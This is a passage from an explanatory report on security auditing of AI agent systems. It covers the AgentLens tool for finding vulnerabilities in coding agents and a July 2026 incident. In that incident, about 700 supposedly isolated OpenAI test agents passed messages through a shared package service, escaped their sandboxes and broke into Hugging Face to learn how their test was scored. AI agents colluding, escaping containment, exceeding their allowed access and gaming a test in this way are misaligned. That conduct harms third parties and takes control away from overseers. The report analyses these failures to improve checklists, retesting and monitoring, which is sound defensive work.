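| Cline | 58 | 16 | 1.1 | 8 | 38 |
| Roo-Code | 31 | 11 | 1.8 | 10 | 35 |
| Total | 535 | 70 | | 44 | 200 |

Each agent had 14 paths on average, and tests confirmed a vulnerability on 63 percent of them. Twelve of the 44 vulnerabilities have entries in the public CVE register of software flaws. The graph also saved work, because pairing each of the 535 components with each of OWASP's ten risks would have produced 5,350 items.

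Not all 44 vulnerabilities came from combinations of components. In MetaGPT and Cline, the average path had about one weak component, so a good item-by-item check might have found most of the 14 vulnerabilities there. Aider is a clearer example of a combination. One component picked out web addresses from text and another fetched them, but neither checked whether an address pointed inside a private network. Aider asked the user to confirm each request, so an auditor could have ticked "human approval" even though the approval step didn't check the destination either.

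Lv and colleagues compared their system, AgentLens, with two earlier tools. AgentFuzz tries to trigger flaws with single prompts, and Agent Audit reads the code without running it. On Langflow, a program for building agents, AgentLens found 11 vulnerabilities, AgentFuzz found three and Agent Audit found none. On Aider, AgentLens found eight, AgentFuzz found none and Agent Audit found three.

The researchers also tested four versions of AgentLens, each with one part removed. One had no information about weaknesses, one had none about defences, one had no graph, and one delivered each test without building up a task over several turns. On Aider, all four found fewer vulnerabilities than the full system. Without information about defences, AgentLens wrote tests that Aider's filters rejected before they reached the weak component. A tester could easily have mistaken those rejections for proof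 that the component was safe.

The full AgentLens system also misses flaws. Lv and colleagues collected 20 publicly known flaws in the agent OpenClaw, and AgentLens found 15 of them with no false alarms. The language model it relies on found none, two and two in three attempts by itself, so the graph clearly helps. When Lv and colleagues repeated the tests on Aider five times with the same graph, four runs confirmed seven vulnerabilities each and one confirmed eight. The 26 paths with no confirmed vulnerability may therefore include some that a better test would have exposed.

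AgentLens also needs the agent's source code, prompts, permission settings and defences. A frontier company could run it on its own systems, but an outside auditor with only a customer's account could not. Lv and colleagues studied open-source coding agents, so it is unclear how well the method would work on the far larger systems where frontier companies train and host their models. Those systems also contain services that many agents share, and a graph drawn from one agent's code may omit those services.

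### Which boundaries failed in the Hugging Face break-in

A shared service of this kind was central to the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks, some of which were impossible because of mistakes in the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

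The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts. Their agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so most of the evidence about the safeguards comes from OpenAI's own published technical report. The table lists the boundaries that failed, with a judgement on whether separate checks would have revealed each problem.

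| Boundary | What failed | Would a separate check have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| Between agents | All of them could use the same package service, and they left messages there | Only a test of whether two isolated agents could communicate |
| Between the test environment and the internet | The package service had flaws that nobody knew about | A test for direct connections would have passed; a search for flaws in the service might have found them |
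| Between an agent's sandbox and the machine running it | Two agents gained full control of the virtual machine | Possibly, if skilled testers had tried to escape |
| Between the public and Hugging Face accounts | Users had left working access keys on public pages | Yes, a search for exposed keys |
| Between Hugging Face's data-processing machines and its other systems | Agents ran commands on 41 of these machines and went on to gain administrative access elsewhere | Partly, through a check of what those machines could reach |

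People who build checklists can learn the most from the gap between agents. According to METR, the agents could write messages using only the minimal permissions they needed to install software. An auditor who checked those permissions one by one would have found nothing wrong. The 2014 method would not have helped, because it lists only data flows between components that have to communicate. Two isolated agents don't have to communicate, so the checklist has no item for messages between them. An auditor can easily add a test that starts two agents, has one leave a harmless marker in every service it can reach, and checks whether the other can read it.

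Several of the other weaknesses could also have appeared as failed checklist items, but an auditor might have rated each as minor. For example, a Hugging Face user's exposed key looks irrelevant to a test environment with no internet access. OpenAI concludes that agents can combine weaknesses into attack paths that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately".

People at OpenAI had nevertheless noticed some of the activity. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an evaluation that was using the package service as a message board, and they advised that it didn't need to be stopped. A better checklist would not have corrected that decision, although STPA, in which analysts consider what happens if nobody gives an order to stop, might have drawn attention to it beforehand. OpenAI has since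 begun monitoring models' reasoning, and found that this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI was testing its own system with hindsight, but the result suggests that the records of individual agents contained clear warnings.

### Why replacing a model affects more than 52 items

Only days earlier, on 5 and 6 July, OpenAI had taken the package service offline, rebuilt it, removed the agents' shared password and blocked the routes they had used. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service then failed. About 35 hours after the last attempt, agents reached the internet again, and they went on to exploit flaws that OpenAI hadn't known about. An auditor who retested the old flaws on 6 July would have correctly passed those checklist items.

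Retesting has to cover more than the thing that somebody changed. Suppose the company in the 199-item example replaces its model and leaves everything else alone. The model runs on the inference server, which has 17 component items. Five data flows begin or end there, and each has seven items:

17 + 5 × 7 = 52

So the company has to retest at least 52 items, about a quarter of the checklist.

The true number is higher because some items outside those 52 also depend on how the model behaves. The checklist has 26 items for harmful help, hidden instructions and harmful combinations of permitted actions, and 11 of them are already among the 52. The other 15 concern other components and flows, such as the flow between the tool server and the document store, where a new model might follow an instruction that the old one ignored. Adding them brings the total to 67, before the auditor removes pairs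 that make no sense.

A more capable model can also make an unchanged security mechanism less effective. A sandbox that contained last year's model may not contain a new one that can find unknown flaws in the sandbox. The company would then have to repeat its escape tests with the new model's abilities in mind, and perhaps add threats to the list. It can still rely on earlier results from permission tests at the tool server if the settings haven't changed.

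Small additions can matter as much as a new model. If the accounts agent gains a sixth permitted action, its permission table needs one more item, but the number of three-step sequences rises from 125 to 216. Each of the 91 new sequences includes the new action, and any of them could break a rule that no sequence of the original five actions broke.

Changes can also do harm in combination. OpenAI warns that gaps often arise from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. One team might give all agents access to a shared cache, and another might later start storing passwords there. Each team could retest its own change and find no fault. A company that makes 20 changes a month has 190 pairs of changes to check, and most companies make far more. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit conclusions expire after a material change. This rule would need to cover the combined effect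 of several changes, since each may seem immaterial on its own.

### What automatic retesting can and cannot do

A company can automate much of this work. After each change, it could rerun every permission test and every fixed set of attacks and get a list of results that differ from the previous version's. AgentLens took about 40 minutes per agent, so it could run overnight. It also builds its graph from the source code, so rebuilding the graph each time can bring new components into the tests without anyone adding them to a diagram.

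Automatic tests can also catch some combined changes by checking properties of the whole system, such as "No agent can read another agent's data." Such a test can detect a violation whichever change caused it. AI testers, like the models OpenAI used to look for ways out of its training environment, may find routes that no person thought of. But they need strong containment, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were also taking part in a security test.

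People still have to decide which properties matter. An automatic test would have reported that agents were exchanging messages only if a person had first specified that they shouldn't. People also have to decide whether to add a threat to the list when a model gains a new ability.

Retesting also takes time to catch a mistake. If a company tests every 24 hours, a new gap stays open for 12 hours on average before the next test starts. In July, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrative access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. A nightly test might not have found the opening until most of the damage was done, so a company with agents of that ability also needs live monitoring and a way to stop them quickly.
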